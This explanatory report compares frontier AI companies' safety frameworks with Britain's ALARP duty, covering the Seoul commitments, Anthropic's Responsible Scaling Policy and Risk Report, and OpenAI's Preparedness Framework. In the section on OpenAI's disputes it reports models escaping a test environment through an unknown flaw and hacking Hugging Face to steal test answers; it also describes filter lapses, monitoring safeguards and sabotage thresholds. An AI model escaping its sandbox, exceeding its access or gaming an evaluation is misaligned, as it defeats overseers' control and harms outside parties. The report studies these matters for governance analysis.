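# Do frontier AI companies accept an open-ended duty to reduce risk, or do they prefer fixed thresholds?

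## Two ways to limit risk, and what companies promised in Seoul

Frontier AI companies develop the most capable general-purpose AI models. Three of the leading ones, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, each publish a safety framework, a policy for assessing and limiting severe risks from those models. These risks include help with building biological weapons, large cyberattacks and loss of human control over an AI system. Anthropic's framework is called the Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's the Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind's the Frontier Safety Framework. In May 2024, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, which owns DeepMind, also signed the same voluntary commitments at an AI summit in Seoul.

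A safety rule can set a fixed threshold, which requires the company to keep risk below a stated level but not to reduce it further. It can also impose an open-ended duty, which requires the company to keep reducing risk for as long as a further step is reasonable, however low the risk already is. Under either kind of rule, some residual risk remains after the safeguards are in place. A company under an open-ended duty must be able to explain why it did not remove more of that risk, while a company that meets a fixed threshold does not have to.

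### The British duty to reduce risk

The standard example of an open-ended duty is Britain's Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974, which requires employers to control risks "so far as is reasonably practicable". Risk specialists call this standard ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable"), and the regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), treats the two phrases as interchangeable.

The test is older than the Act. In *Edwards v National Coal Board*, a 1949 Court of Appeal case, Lord Justice Asquith said a mine owner must weigh the risk against the sacrifice needed to avert it, "whether in money, time or trouble". The owner may leave out a safety measure only by showing "a gross disproportion between them", with the risk insignificant beside the sacrifice. The burden of proof therefore falls on whoever creates the risk.

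In ordinary cost-benefit analysis, as HSE explains in *ALARP "at a glance"*, a company adopts a measure only if the benefits outweigh the costs. Under ALARP, it must adopt the measure unless the cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit, so a safeguard can be compulsory even if it costs more than it is worth. HSE gives deliberately easy examples. Spending £1 million to spare five workers bruised knees is grossly disproportionate, but spending the same amount to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people is clearly not.

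There is no formula for the cases in between. According to HSE's guidance on cost-benefit analysis, the courts have never settled which factors count, so HSE judges case by case, with some rules of thumb. Its nuclear inspectors start from a submission to the 1987 inquiry into the Sizewell B power station, which allowed costs of up to three times the benefits for risks to workers. For risks to the public, the multiple was two where the risk was low and ten where it was high. This is a form of proportionality, the principle that the burden of a safeguard should match the size of the risk it addresses, but tilted towards safety.

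Inspectors seldom need to calculate how the risk compares with the sacrifice needed to reduce it, because they usually compare an employer's controls with good practice that HSE has already recognised. A new technology may have no such practice, and frontier AI would presumably start without any. The employer then has to ask what more it could do, and HSE presumes that the employer will take those further measures unless the comparison of risk and sacrifice shows otherwise.

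The duty is open-ended, but at any given moment it has a stopping point, which moves as technology and evidence change and which the employer cannot fix in advance. HSE's list of fallacies about ALARP includes the beliefs that it requires continually rising standards, every conceivable control, or an end to accidents. Employers should review new methods from time to time, but they need not adopt the best available one if its cost is grossly disproportionate. Good evidence that a hazard is smaller than people thought can justify looser controls. A strict standard does not become the legal minimum just because a few firms have adopted it, and a firm that set itself a higher standard may drop back to the accepted one.

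*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) cites complaints that ALARP is vague, encourages harmful risk aversion and stifles innovation. A legal quibble is that *Edwards* was a personal-injury claim, not a criminal case, and predates the Act that HSE uses it to interpret (SHP Online, *Legislation and proportionality reckoning with risk*).

British regulation uses numerical limits alongside the duty. After the Sizewell B inquiry, Sir Frank Layfield recommended that HSE publish guidelines on tolerable levels of risk from nuclear power stations, and it did. Koessler and colleagues report that in the British nuclear industry, a risk of death to a member of the public is "unacceptable" above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year and "broadly acceptable" below 1 in 1,000,000. Between the two figures, the operator may run the risk only if it is ALARP. HSE applies the same scheme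 to major industrial hazards in its *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*. A regulator can therefore combine a fixed limit with an open-ended duty, forbidding the worst risks outright and making companies work on the rest.

### Risk thresholds and capability thresholds

AI policy uses two kinds of threshold. A risk threshold sets a limit on how likely and how severe a harm may be. In American aviation, for example, failures that would prevent safe flight and landing should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. A capability threshold is a level of model ability that triggers extra safeguards or review, such as being able to give a novice working instructions for a biological weapon. Company frameworks mainly use capability thresholds, as the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (2025) describes.

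A capability is only a proxy for risk, because the harm also depends on how many people want to misuse the model, what means they have and how well society has prepared. A company can therefore know that its model has crossed a capability threshold and still have little idea how large the danger is. Koessler and colleagues nevertheless recommend that companies rely mainly on capability thresholds for now, because they can test capabilities far more reliably than they can estimate risk. Risk is hard to estimate because there is little data on past incidents, the worst events are rare, and knowledge is split between companies, which know the models, and governments, which know the attackers.

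Koessler and colleagues proposed in 2024 that companies use risk thresholds to set capability thresholds. A company first decides how much risk is acceptable. It then maps how a capability could lead to harm and sets the capability threshold at the level where the risk would exceed that limit unless safeguards reduced it. Without the first step, a capability threshold rests on an unstated view of what risk is acceptable. They observed that companies mostly asked whether a capability *could* lead to large-scale harm and paid less attention to how likely it was.

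Fixing the limit beforehand is attractive because companies have strong incentives to find a risk acceptable after they have built the product. But a fixed limit also gives them a reason to produce low estimates of risk. An open-ended duty would not solve this problem, because a company that wanted to avoid a safeguard could understate the risk it removes or overstate its cost. An outsider would also have to check two numbers, compared with one under a threshold.

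Choosing the limit is no easier. Depending on the industry and country, regulators accept a yearly chance of between 1 in 100 billion and 1 in a million that an accident kills 1,000 people. Koessler and colleagues think regulators have the most legitimacy to set the limit for AI.

Limiting risk also requires deciding which risk to count. Cyberattacks happened before AI, so it makes sense to ask how much a model adds. In their policies, companies often consider marginal risk, the risk one developer's model adds to what other available models already pose. Koessler and colleagues use the term more broadly, for the increase that AI causes over some baseline, and warn that the choice of baseline is unsettled. If the baseline includes the systems a company expects from its competitors, each company could behave recklessly partly because it expects the others to.

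### An invented example

In an invented example, a rule allows at most a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of a harm costing $200 billion. A company's model has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing that harm, a tenth of the limit. The expected loss is $200 billion divided by 10,000, or $20 million a year. An extra safeguard would cut the chance to 1 in 100,000 and the expected loss to $2 million, so it is worth $18 million a year.

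The rule and the price determine whether the company must adopt it. In the ALARP column, the assumed threshold for a grossly disproportionate cost is ten times the benefit, here $180 million.

| Yearly cost of the safeguard | Fixed threshold | Plain cost-benefit | ALARP, factor of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million | Not required | Required | Required |
| $50 million | Not required | Not required | Required |
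| $500 million | Not required | Not required | Not required |

The threshold does not require the safeguard, whether it costs $10 million or $10, because the model was already under the limit.

The ALARP result depends on the factor. Ten is HSE's rule of thumb for high risks to the public. With the factor of two HSE records for low risks, the ceiling drops to $36 million and the $50 million safeguard is no longer compulsory. The duty also weakens as risk falls. Cutting the risk another tenfold, to 1 in 1,000,000, would be worth only $1.8 million a year, and even with a factor of ten the company could refuse to pay more than $18 million for it.

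A good reason to combine ALARP with a fixed limit is that the limit still applies when reducing a high risk is very expensive. Suppose the model's risk were 1 in 500, twice the permitted level. Reducing it to the limit would save an expected $200 million a year, but the only way to do so would cost $5 billion a year. ALARP alone would let the company carry on without the reduction, since the cost is 25 times the benefit. With a fixed limit, the company would have to pay or stop.

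### What the companies signed in Seoul

The UK government published the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments* on 21 May 2024, at the summit it hosted with South Korea. Sixteen companies signed at first, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and IBM. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit* also lists signatories from outside the United States, including Mistral AI in France, G42 in the United Arab Emirates, Samsung and Naver in South Korea, and Zhipu in China. The government later added more names, the last in February 2025.

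The text's central promise is to set thresholds at which severe risks, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable". Companies may define these thresholds by model capabilities, estimates of risk, the safeguards in place or the context of deployment, so a signatory can keep the promise without stating a probability of harm.

Each company also sets its own thresholds. The law firm Freshfields, summarising the commitments for clients, wrote that each company's framework would set out the thresholds at which risks "would be deemed by it to be 'intolerable'". The commitments call for input from trusted actors, including home governments "as appropriate", but give nobody a veto. At the same summit, 27 nations separately agreed to work on shared risk thresholds, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*.

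A company must explain how it will keep risk within its thresholds. If a model reaches one, the company may continue only if it judges that residual risk would stay below the threshold. In the document's strongest promise, the signatories undertake "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if no mitigation can keep risk below the thresholds (quoted in ITPro's *Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Google just promised to halt AI development*). This promise makes no exception for cost, so on paper it is stricter than ALARP, which always lets a company argue that the cost of reducing a risk further is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. However, a company that sets its own thresholds can choose ones it does not expect to reach.

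A company already below its thresholds must still assess risks across the life of a model, including, "as appropriate", before and during training. It must also keep investing in its ability to assess and mitigate risk, and look for additional mitigations as needed. This is the nearest the text comes to an open-ended duty, but those mitigations are meant to keep risks below the thresholds. The company in the invented example could therefore turn down the $10 million safeguard without breaking any promise.

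The commitments do weigh drawbacks against benefits in one passage, on transparency, quoted in *What information should be shared with whom "before and during training"?* (Belfield, 2025). Companies may withhold information from the public where disclosure would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets "to a degree disproportionate to the societal benefit". This weighing limits what a company owes, whereas the same kind of weighing in ALARP obliges it to do more.

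### How the published thresholds score

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) compares the frameworks that twelve companies had published with risk management in industries such as nuclear power and aviation. Six other signatories, including Mistral AI and Zhipu, had not published one. The researchers, from SaferAI, scored each framework on 65 weighted criteria, from 0% if it did not mention a practice to 100% if it met the highest standard. Two researchers did the initial scoring and two more reviewed it for consistency.

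Anthropic had the highest overall score, 34%, and the median was 18%. The results on thresholds are more informative. A risk threshold specifies the maximum risk a company will accept, which the study calls "risk tolerance."

| Criterion | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Setting a risk tolerance, overall | 7% | 16% | 4% | 22% |
| Tolerance described at least in words | 25% | 50% | 10% | 75% |
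| Tolerance given as severity times probability | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Risk indicators, mainly capability thresholds, described in words | 50% | 50% | 25% | 50% |
| Reasons why thresholds and safeguards keep risk below the tolerance | 10% | 25% | 50% | 25% |

All twelve companies scored zero on the third row. OpenAI came closer than most. It defined severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but it did not state what probability of such harm it would accept, like the 1 in 1,000 in the invented example. The companies' thresholds describe what a model can do, and their frameworks give little indication of how much risk a model below those thresholds poses.

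These scores measure only what companies publish, and a company may do more or less than that. Stelling and colleagues concede that their benchmark is aspirational and their scoring partly subjective. Koessler and colleagues would probably excuse some of the zeros, since they doubted that anyone could yet estimate these risks well enough to base decisions on a number alone. Stelling and colleagues take a harder line, arguing that without a stated tolerance, outsiders cannot tell whether a company's safeguards are sufficient or whether its standards have slipped.

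The study's 65 criteria reward a company for stating a risk tolerance and showing that it stays below it, but none of them measures whether the company keeps reducing risk after that. A framework could earn full marks without containing an open-ended duty, so a low score is not evidence that a company has rejected one. Finding that out requires reading the frameworks themselves, including a newer one for Anthropic, since the study scored version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, from May 2025, and Anthropic released version 3 in February 2026.

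## Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy

Until February 2026, Anthropic promised to keep risk under a limit regardless of what other companies did. Version 2.2 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that would "keep risks below acceptable levels".

Anthropic relied on capability thresholds, each tied to a set of safeguards called an AI Safety Level (ASL), and did not define acceptable risk numerically. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the research organisation GovAI, Anthropic originally committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level.

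By early 2026, Anthropic was struggling to tell whether its models had crossed a threshold. On 10 February, it concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 could not yet fully automate entry-level AI research, but admitted that ruling this out required assessments that were "more subjective than we would like". Two weeks later it released version 3.0 of the policy, a complete rewrite that dropped the unilateral promise. It has revised the policy four times since, and the latest version appears to be 3.4, from 8 July 2026.

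Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) explains the change as a response to a collective action problem. No single developer controls the total risk from AI. If Anthropic stopped to build safeguards while others continued without them, the least careful developers would set the pace, and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research. The world could end up less safe than if Anthropic had continued. Anthropic concedes that this situation "has not yet arisen", but thinks it likely enough to prepare for.

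This is a serious argument against a limit that can force a company to stop, but a much weaker one against an open-ended duty. A company under ALARP could count the ground it would lose to reckless competitors as part of the sacrifice, and it would still have to adopt inexpensive safeguards that barely slow it down. Anthropic gave up its fixed limit without taking on that duty.

### How version 3.4 works

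For each capability threshold, Anthropic now sets out a plan for itself and a recommendation for the whole industry. It expects to carry out its own plan whatever its competitors do, but it will not commit to following the industry recommendation if they don't.

| What AI systems can do | Anthropic's own plan | Recommendation for all frontier developers |
|---|---|---|
| Help people with basic technical training make known types of chemical or biological weapon | Keep its ASL-3 protections at least as strong as they are | A strong argument that individuals and small teams do not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe |
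| Replace the rare experts needed to develop novel weapons of this kind | Extend protections of ASL-3 strength to more uses, and advise policymakers | The same argument for well-resourced attackers, probably with security near RAND's SL4 |
| Commit sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much likelier | Report on capabilities, monitoring and risk | A strong argument that the systems will not do this |
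| Automate research and development, or dramatically speed it up | Security research, logging of all critical AI development, alignment tests, better attacks on its own safeguards, external review | A strong argument covering states, company insiders and the models themselves |

ASL-3 protections include classifiers that block dangerous requests, access controls for users exempt from those classifiers, and measures against theft of the model. SL4 is the second-highest of five security levels defined by RAND, an American research organisation.

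Anthropic expects to meet the industry standard for known weapons and for sabotage, but does not guarantee it. The gap between what it plans and what it recommends is wider in the other two areas. For novel weapons, it plans ASL-3-strength protections but recommends something close to SL4. For automated research, it expects to lead the industry but says it cannot guarantee a level of safety by itself.

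A model that crosses the automated-research threshold counts as "highly capable", which triggers rules beyond those in the threshold's own table row. Anthropic would consider the threshold crossed if models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. It would also consider it crossed if the pace of AI progress doubled, automation plausibly explained much of the increase, and further acceleration seemed likely. Doubling means two years of progress in one. If computing power and algorithmic efficiency each tripled in a normal year, a combined ninefold gain, a year at double the pace would bring a gain of about 81 times.

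Earlier versions of the policy listed the controls that each level required. Anthropic found these lists "overly rigid" for future models, and now recommends that developers make a "strong argument" instead. This resembles a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-backed argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. A developer can choose its own safeguards but has to explain why they work. However, Anthropic gives no test for when an argument is strong, and acknowledges that developers may disagree widely about what counts as good risk assessment. It would prefer third parties to judge the arguments, probably under regulation. Once a developer has shown that catastrophe is not significantly more likely, the standard does not require it to reduce the remaining risk.

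Anthropic comes closer to an open-ended duty in its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of goals for its safety work. It must report whether it met them and set new ones when it does, and it will "strive" not to weaken a goal merely because it cannot reach it. One goal from February 2026 was to develop an internal method that could find jailbreaks (ways around a model's safeguards) as well as all the participants in its bug bounty programme combined. According to *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, Anthropic achieved this on 6 October, almost three months early. The Roadmap sets no final level of safety, but Anthropic chooses the goals and does not treat them as "hard commitments". A useful safeguard that is easy to adopt remains optional if it is not on the list.

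Anthropic must also publish a Risk Report every three to six months. For each threat, the company assesses the absolute risk that remains after its safeguards and explains whether the benefits to the world justify that risk. Internal experts draft the report and colleagues criticise it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether development and deployment may go ahead.

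Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that elects some of the directors, normally receive the report after that decision. But if marginal risk plays a major role in the case for going ahead, both must explicitly approve the report. If Anthropic relies on marginal risk when the industry's overall risk is high, it must also compare its models and safeguards with those of competitors, and describe what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation.

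Under ALARP, a company also weighs costs and benefits, but it does so separately for each further safeguard. In the invented example, a model carried an expected loss of $20 million a year, and a $10 million safeguard would have removed $18 million of that loss. If the model also brings benefits of $1 billion a year, those benefits justify the risk with or without the safeguard, so Anthropic's test would not require the company to adopt it. ALARP would, because the $1 billion doesn't affect whether the safeguard is worth its cost.

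### Commitments that depend on competitors

Appendix A of the policy contains three commitments that depend on what other developers do. The first applies when Anthropic has or is about to have a highly capable model, and it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. Anthropic must then have a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. Until it does, it will delay development and deployment as needed, unless it no longer believes it has a significant lead.

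The second applies when Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor that has highly capable models, or will soon have them, can make strong arguments for safety. Anthropic will then match or exceed those competitors' overall risk reduction for its own highly capable models, again delaying if necessary.

These two commitments restore something like the old limit in cases where stopping would not give a less careful company the lead. Neither applies in a close race with even one careless competitor, which is the situation Anthropic's collective action argument describes. Both also require evidence about competitors that Anthropic admits it will often lack.

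The third commitment, "general upleveling", covers models of any capability. Anthropic will make "a significant effort" to match a competitor's safeguard if it has strong evidence that the safeguard is significantly better than its own against one of Anthropic's priority risks, and if it could match it at comparable or lower cost. It will "not necessarily delay" a model in the meantime.

This amounts to a limited duty to keep improving. The duty does not end when risk falls to a certain level, so a company that had already met its thresholds would still have to act. But Anthropic has to act only after a competitor has done so first, whereas a British employer must look for further measures itself. Even then, Anthropic only has to make an effort, which need not succeed before release. If every company waited for another to act, the clause would not require any of them to do anything.

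The clause is stricter than British practice in one respect, because a single competitor's better safeguard is enough to trigger it. Anthropic also compares its own cost with the competitor's, not with the value of the risk reduction. Anthropic might have to try to match the safeguard in the invented example at $50 million if a competitor had paid that much, even though cost-benefit analysis would reject it at that price. It could ignore the $10 million version if no competitor had adopted it.

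### The August 2026 Risk Report

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) covers its models as of 15 July, including Model 2, an unreleased system for internal use. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz goes through the findings in detail in *Anthropic Risk Report*. Anthropic rated the risk as low for misalignment, automated research, and biological and chemical weapons. It raised the misalignment rating from "very low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents, and was less confident than before in its rating for automated research.

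Mowshowitz doubts that labels such as "low" and "very low" have strict definitions, but Anthropic gave rough numbers for novel biological weapons. It put the chance that a given threat actor attempts to develop one at 1–10%, the chance that an attempt succeeds at 1–10%, and the chance that someone then releases the weapon, deliberately or not, at 5–20% per decade. Multiplying these gives a range from 1 in 200,000 to 1 in 500 per decade for a single actor. The high-end overall estimate was 1 in 50 per decade. Mowshowitz thinks several of the input probabilities are too low, especially for accidental release.

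These estimates go further than the frameworks in Stelling and colleagues' study, none of which stated a tolerance as severity times probability. But the Responsible Scaling Policy sets no probability above which Anthropic would have to stop.

To see how close its models were to replacing researchers, Anthropic tested whether they could diagnose technical problems that its staff had already solved. Model 2 diagnosed 62.8% of them, compared with the 85% that Anthropic thinks would indicate a full substitute. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, agrees in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risk from the July models was low. But METR finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold, the doubling in the pace of progress.

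That judgement matters because crossing the threshold would make the models "highly capable", which could bring the first two competitor commitments into force. Anthropic would also have to obtain an external review of any heavily redacted Risk Report. On 8 July, a week before the date the August report covers, Anthropic revised the threshold to settle a disputed case. Under the revision, the threshold does not count as crossed if overall progress is steady or slowing, even if progress is dramatically faster than it would be without AI tools.

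The benefits Anthropic cited were mainly its conduct as a company, including holding back its Mythos Preview model, refusing certain uses in surveillance and autonomous weapons, supporting some safety laws, and publishing information about risk. It concluded that its continued AI development passes a cost-benefit test. Mowshowitz sees some merit in these claims but points out that Anthropic cannot be objective about them. Judging the company as a whole also doesn't show whether any particular safeguard would have been worth adding.

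The report was more useful as a record of failures. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026) describes an 11-month gap in filtering. According to Mowshowitz, the conversations involved about 50,000 people and bypassed the filters because they were flagged "internal use". Such filters are part of the ASL-3 protections that Anthropic plans to maintain. The policy requires the company to disclose noteworthy lapses of this kind. Mowshowitz had been sceptical of Risk Reports but changed his mind because Anthropic disclosed so many embarrassing lapses.

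Outside scrutiny has been uneven. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can request an external review but had not done so for the August report. METR reviewed parts of it anyway. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on Anthropic's internal version, and Anthropic could veto its publication, though it made no redactions.

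METR had much greater access when it studied automated research for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other AI developers move faster. Readers can see METR's conclusions about risk but cannot check much of the reasoning. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team would now have access similar to an employee's, and that METR would publish its risk assessments.

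### Criticism of the change, and Anthropic's defence

GovAI has mixed views on version 3.0. It would rather a company be honest about its constraints than make commitments it will not keep, but it warns that competitors may use the new version as an excuse. The harm could extend beyond company policy, because California, New York and the European Union have based regulation on frameworks of this kind.

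Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, believes that a company can lead its competitors to improve by setting an example, which he calls a "Race to the Top" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). When recruits join Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he reports that those companies then become much more interested in the practice. This is a reasonable answer to the charge that voluntary action achieves nothing, but it does not remove GovAI's worry, because competitors that copy Anthropic's improvements may also copy its retreats.

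Mowshowitz objects to how readily companies change their thresholds. Anthropic revised its threshold for automated research in April and July 2026, and its threshold for novel weapons in May. Mowshowitz expects that if a model technically crosses a threshold but seems harmless, the company will rewrite the threshold or find another way to ignore it. He wants companies to honour the threshold even then, because committing in advance is meant to stop them from rationalising when a release is near.

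Anthropic defends its July revision by saying that the threshold should capture the start of dramatic self-improvement by AI, which "has proven difficult to operationalize". Mowshowitz accepts that companies must sometimes loosen their rules, since they would never write strict ones if they couldn't relax them later, but he wants a much higher bar for loosening them. He also expects companies to respond to an obvious danger that their thresholds miss, and thinks Anthropic and OpenAI have so far made good decisions about what to release.

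Anthropic has since shown that it will hold back a model. On 30 November 2026 it announced a six-week delay to its next frontier model to strengthen safeguards against unauthorised hacking. Amodei said he could extend the delay "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January" (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). The company's shares rose on the news (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*). One day's trading is weak evidence, but investors apparently did not think a six-week delay would ruin Anthropic's competitive position.

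Anthropic could justify the delay without a threshold. Since version 3.1, its policy has stated explicitly that the company may pause in circumstances its commitments do not cover. Version 3.4 adds that Anthropic would "strongly consider" pausing to make its models safer. Amodei still regards a halt to AI development as infeasible and undesirable, but he argues for slowing down. He writes that the right choices can make the risks "very small", though never zero. An open-ended duty would require Anthropic to keep making those choices for as long as they were reasonable, but the policy leaves most of them to the company's discretion.

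## OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework

In February 2026 Anthropic gave up its unilateral promise to stop development, but OpenAI still has one in writing. If a model reaches the most dangerous level of capability, OpenAI must halt the model's development until the company has specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI had to apply that rule for the first time in August 2026, to a model called Astra.

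### From a risk score to a judgement

In the first version of its framework, from December 2023, OpenAI scored each model's risk as low, medium, high or critical. It could release a model only if the score was medium or lower after mitigation. Risk levels also limited which models it could keep developing, according to the summary in AGORA's *OpenAI Preparedness Framework (Beta)*. The forum post *OpenAI preparedness framework* says OpenAI planned to test models with and without safeguards at least every time effective training compute doubled.

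Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two capability thresholds, High and Critical. It has no low or medium level because OpenAI found that those levels played no part in its work. A High capability significantly increases the risk of severe harm (on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage) through an existing route. A Critical capability opens a new route to severe harm that has no ready precedent.

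| Area | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or makes a threat from start to finish without human intervention |
| Cybersecurity | Automates whole attacks on reasonably hardened targets, or the discovery and exploitation of useful vulnerabilities | Finds and exploits unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in many hardened critical systems without human intervention, or carries out novel attacks given only a broad goal |
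| AI self-improvement | Helps as much as a strong mid-career research engineer assisting every OpenAI researcher | Works as a superhuman research scientist, or cuts the time for a generation of progress to a fifth of what it was in 2024, for several months |

Before releasing a model with High capability, OpenAI must have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. For a model with Critical capability, it must also have them during development, and it must "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard.

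On its own, "minimize" could mean reducing risk as far as possible, which is close to an open-ended duty. "Sufficiently" adds a stopping point, but OpenAI does not define what counts as sufficient. The 2023 version did specify the score a model had to achieve after mitigation. Version 2 fixes the trigger for safeguards in advance but leaves the amount of risk that may remain after them to judgement.

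The Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders, makes that judgement first. It considers how capable the model is, how the capability could lead to severe harm, and how well the safeguards work. It also considers the baseline risk from other companies' models that have crossed the same thresholds. The group then makes a recommendation, which OpenAI's leadership can reject, and a board committee oversees the decision.

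If the safeguards fall short, the group will try to recommend further steps that are "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still mitigating the risk. This is nearly the reverse of ALARP, because the group looks for the least disruptive measures that are sufficient. If it already considered the risk in the invented example sufficiently minimized, it would have no reason to recommend even the $10 million safeguard.

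A good argument for OpenAI's approach is that broad restrictions on a model also block legitimate work, including work that protects people from attack. However, a company applying ALARP can count those losses as part of the sacrifice without making minimal disruption its aim. In version 2, OpenAI comes closest to a continuing duty when it says it expects "to continuously improve our safeguards over time". OpenAI does not say how much improvement would be enough, or what would justify refusing an improvement.

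### When a competitor has weaker safeguards

Version 2 also allows OpenAI to lower its safeguards if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable protection. OpenAI must first "rigorously confirm" that this has happened. The change must not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and OpenAI must publicly acknowledge it, remain more protective than the other developer, and share information to support that claim.

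These conditions are stricter than just matching a rival, but the last one offers little protection if the rival has almost no safeguards. Protection then depends largely on the first condition and the baseline chosen for it. If a competitor's model already gives attackers most of what they need, a weaker safeguard at OpenAI adds little to the total risk.

Under its general upleveling clause, Anthropic should try to match a competitor's better safeguard. Version 2 of OpenAI's framework has no equivalent clause. OpenAI can relax its requirements when a competitor's safeguards are weaker, but it does not have to tighten them just because a competitor's safeguards improve.

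### How OpenAI accepts a risk

In May 2026 OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to explain how it meets Californian and European legal requirements. OpenAI (2026) wrote in the announcement that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks.

The newer framework covers smaller disasters, starting at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident. To decide whether a residual risk is acceptable, OpenAI considers the scale and probability of the harm, the capability tier the model has reached, and whether the safeguards are sufficient and proportionate to the risk. It also allows for "appropriate safety margins". If the residual risk is unacceptable, OpenAI will not deploy the model without further measures that "sufficiently minimize" it.

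OpenAI must also record why it considers the risk acceptable and what foreseeable conditions would undermine that conclusion, which gives the company a reason to revisit its decision when something changes. But it does not have to record why it left out a further safeguard, and it gives no probability at which a risk stops being acceptable.

A safety margin makes a threshold stricter without making the duty open-ended. With a tenfold margin, the invented company would use a limit of 1 in 10,000 instead of 1 in 1,000. Its model would just meet that limit, and the company could still refuse every further safeguard.

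### Disputes before Astra

In February 2026, GPT-5.3-Codex became the first model OpenAI rated High for cybersecurity. Safety experts accused the company of omitting the misalignment safeguards that its framework required for large-scale internal use. OpenAI replied that the requirement applied only to models that could also act independently over long periods. The framework's table includes that condition in its description of the risk but not in its list of required safeguards.

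In a more serious case in July, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model used a previously unknown software flaw to break out of a test environment. They then hacked the AI company Hugging Face to steal the answers to the cybersecurity test they were taking. Nolan reported in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has...* (2026) that several experts thought the models had reached the Critical threshold.

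Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog the Midas Project, agreed on a plain reading of the threshold but saw room for dispute, because it was unclear whether the flaws the models exploited would satisfy the phrase "of all severity levels". That phrase appears in only one of the two tests for Critical, and a model can also qualify by carrying out a novel attack from start to finish. OpenAI did not answer Nolan's questions about the threshold, and in August it said it had assessed Sol as High.

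OpenAI had not been monitoring the model that escaped. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company had underestimated what the model could do (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). Any rule that ties safeguards to measured or expected capability can fail when a company underestimates a model. A company under an open-ended duty could also underestimate a model, but it would have to justify leaving any capable model unmonitored when monitoring was affordable.

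### How OpenAI applied the Critical threshold to Astra

OpenAI gave its first warning about Astra on 7 August 2026. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) said the company could not rule out that Astra, which had played no part in the Hugging Face attack, had reached the Critical threshold. OpenAI paused internal work on the model where that work did not yet meet stricter security controls, and let other work continue. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI would slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards.

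OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, described a wider slowdown. OpenAI had paused reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for successful behaviour) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. OpenAI also said it would "evolve" the Preparedness Framework because it needed an approach that went beyond the current one.

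By then OpenAI had introduced stronger isolation for code that models write, network controls meant to prevent a single breach from giving access to the internet, and monitoring of every token a model produces. The monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the inference it covered. OpenAI required it for training and evaluations involving tools on any model at least as capable as Sol, which it had rated only High. The company was therefore willing to use a compute-intensive safeguard below the Critical threshold, after an incident had shown why it was needed.

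OpenAI restarted the large training run on 28 August. On 1 September it designated Astra as Critical and concluded that its safeguards were sufficient for release (OpenAI, *Path to Astra*, 2026). It released the model two days later (OpenAI, *Safety overview*, 2026).

Strong evidence supported the designation. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn known vulnerabilities into working attacks. Because some of those problems might have been in Astra's training data, OpenAI built a newer test from 20 recently disclosed flaws. Astra found and exploited two previously unknown flaws during that test. In separate expert-led tests, it broke out of a hardened browser's sandbox and gained full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user account.

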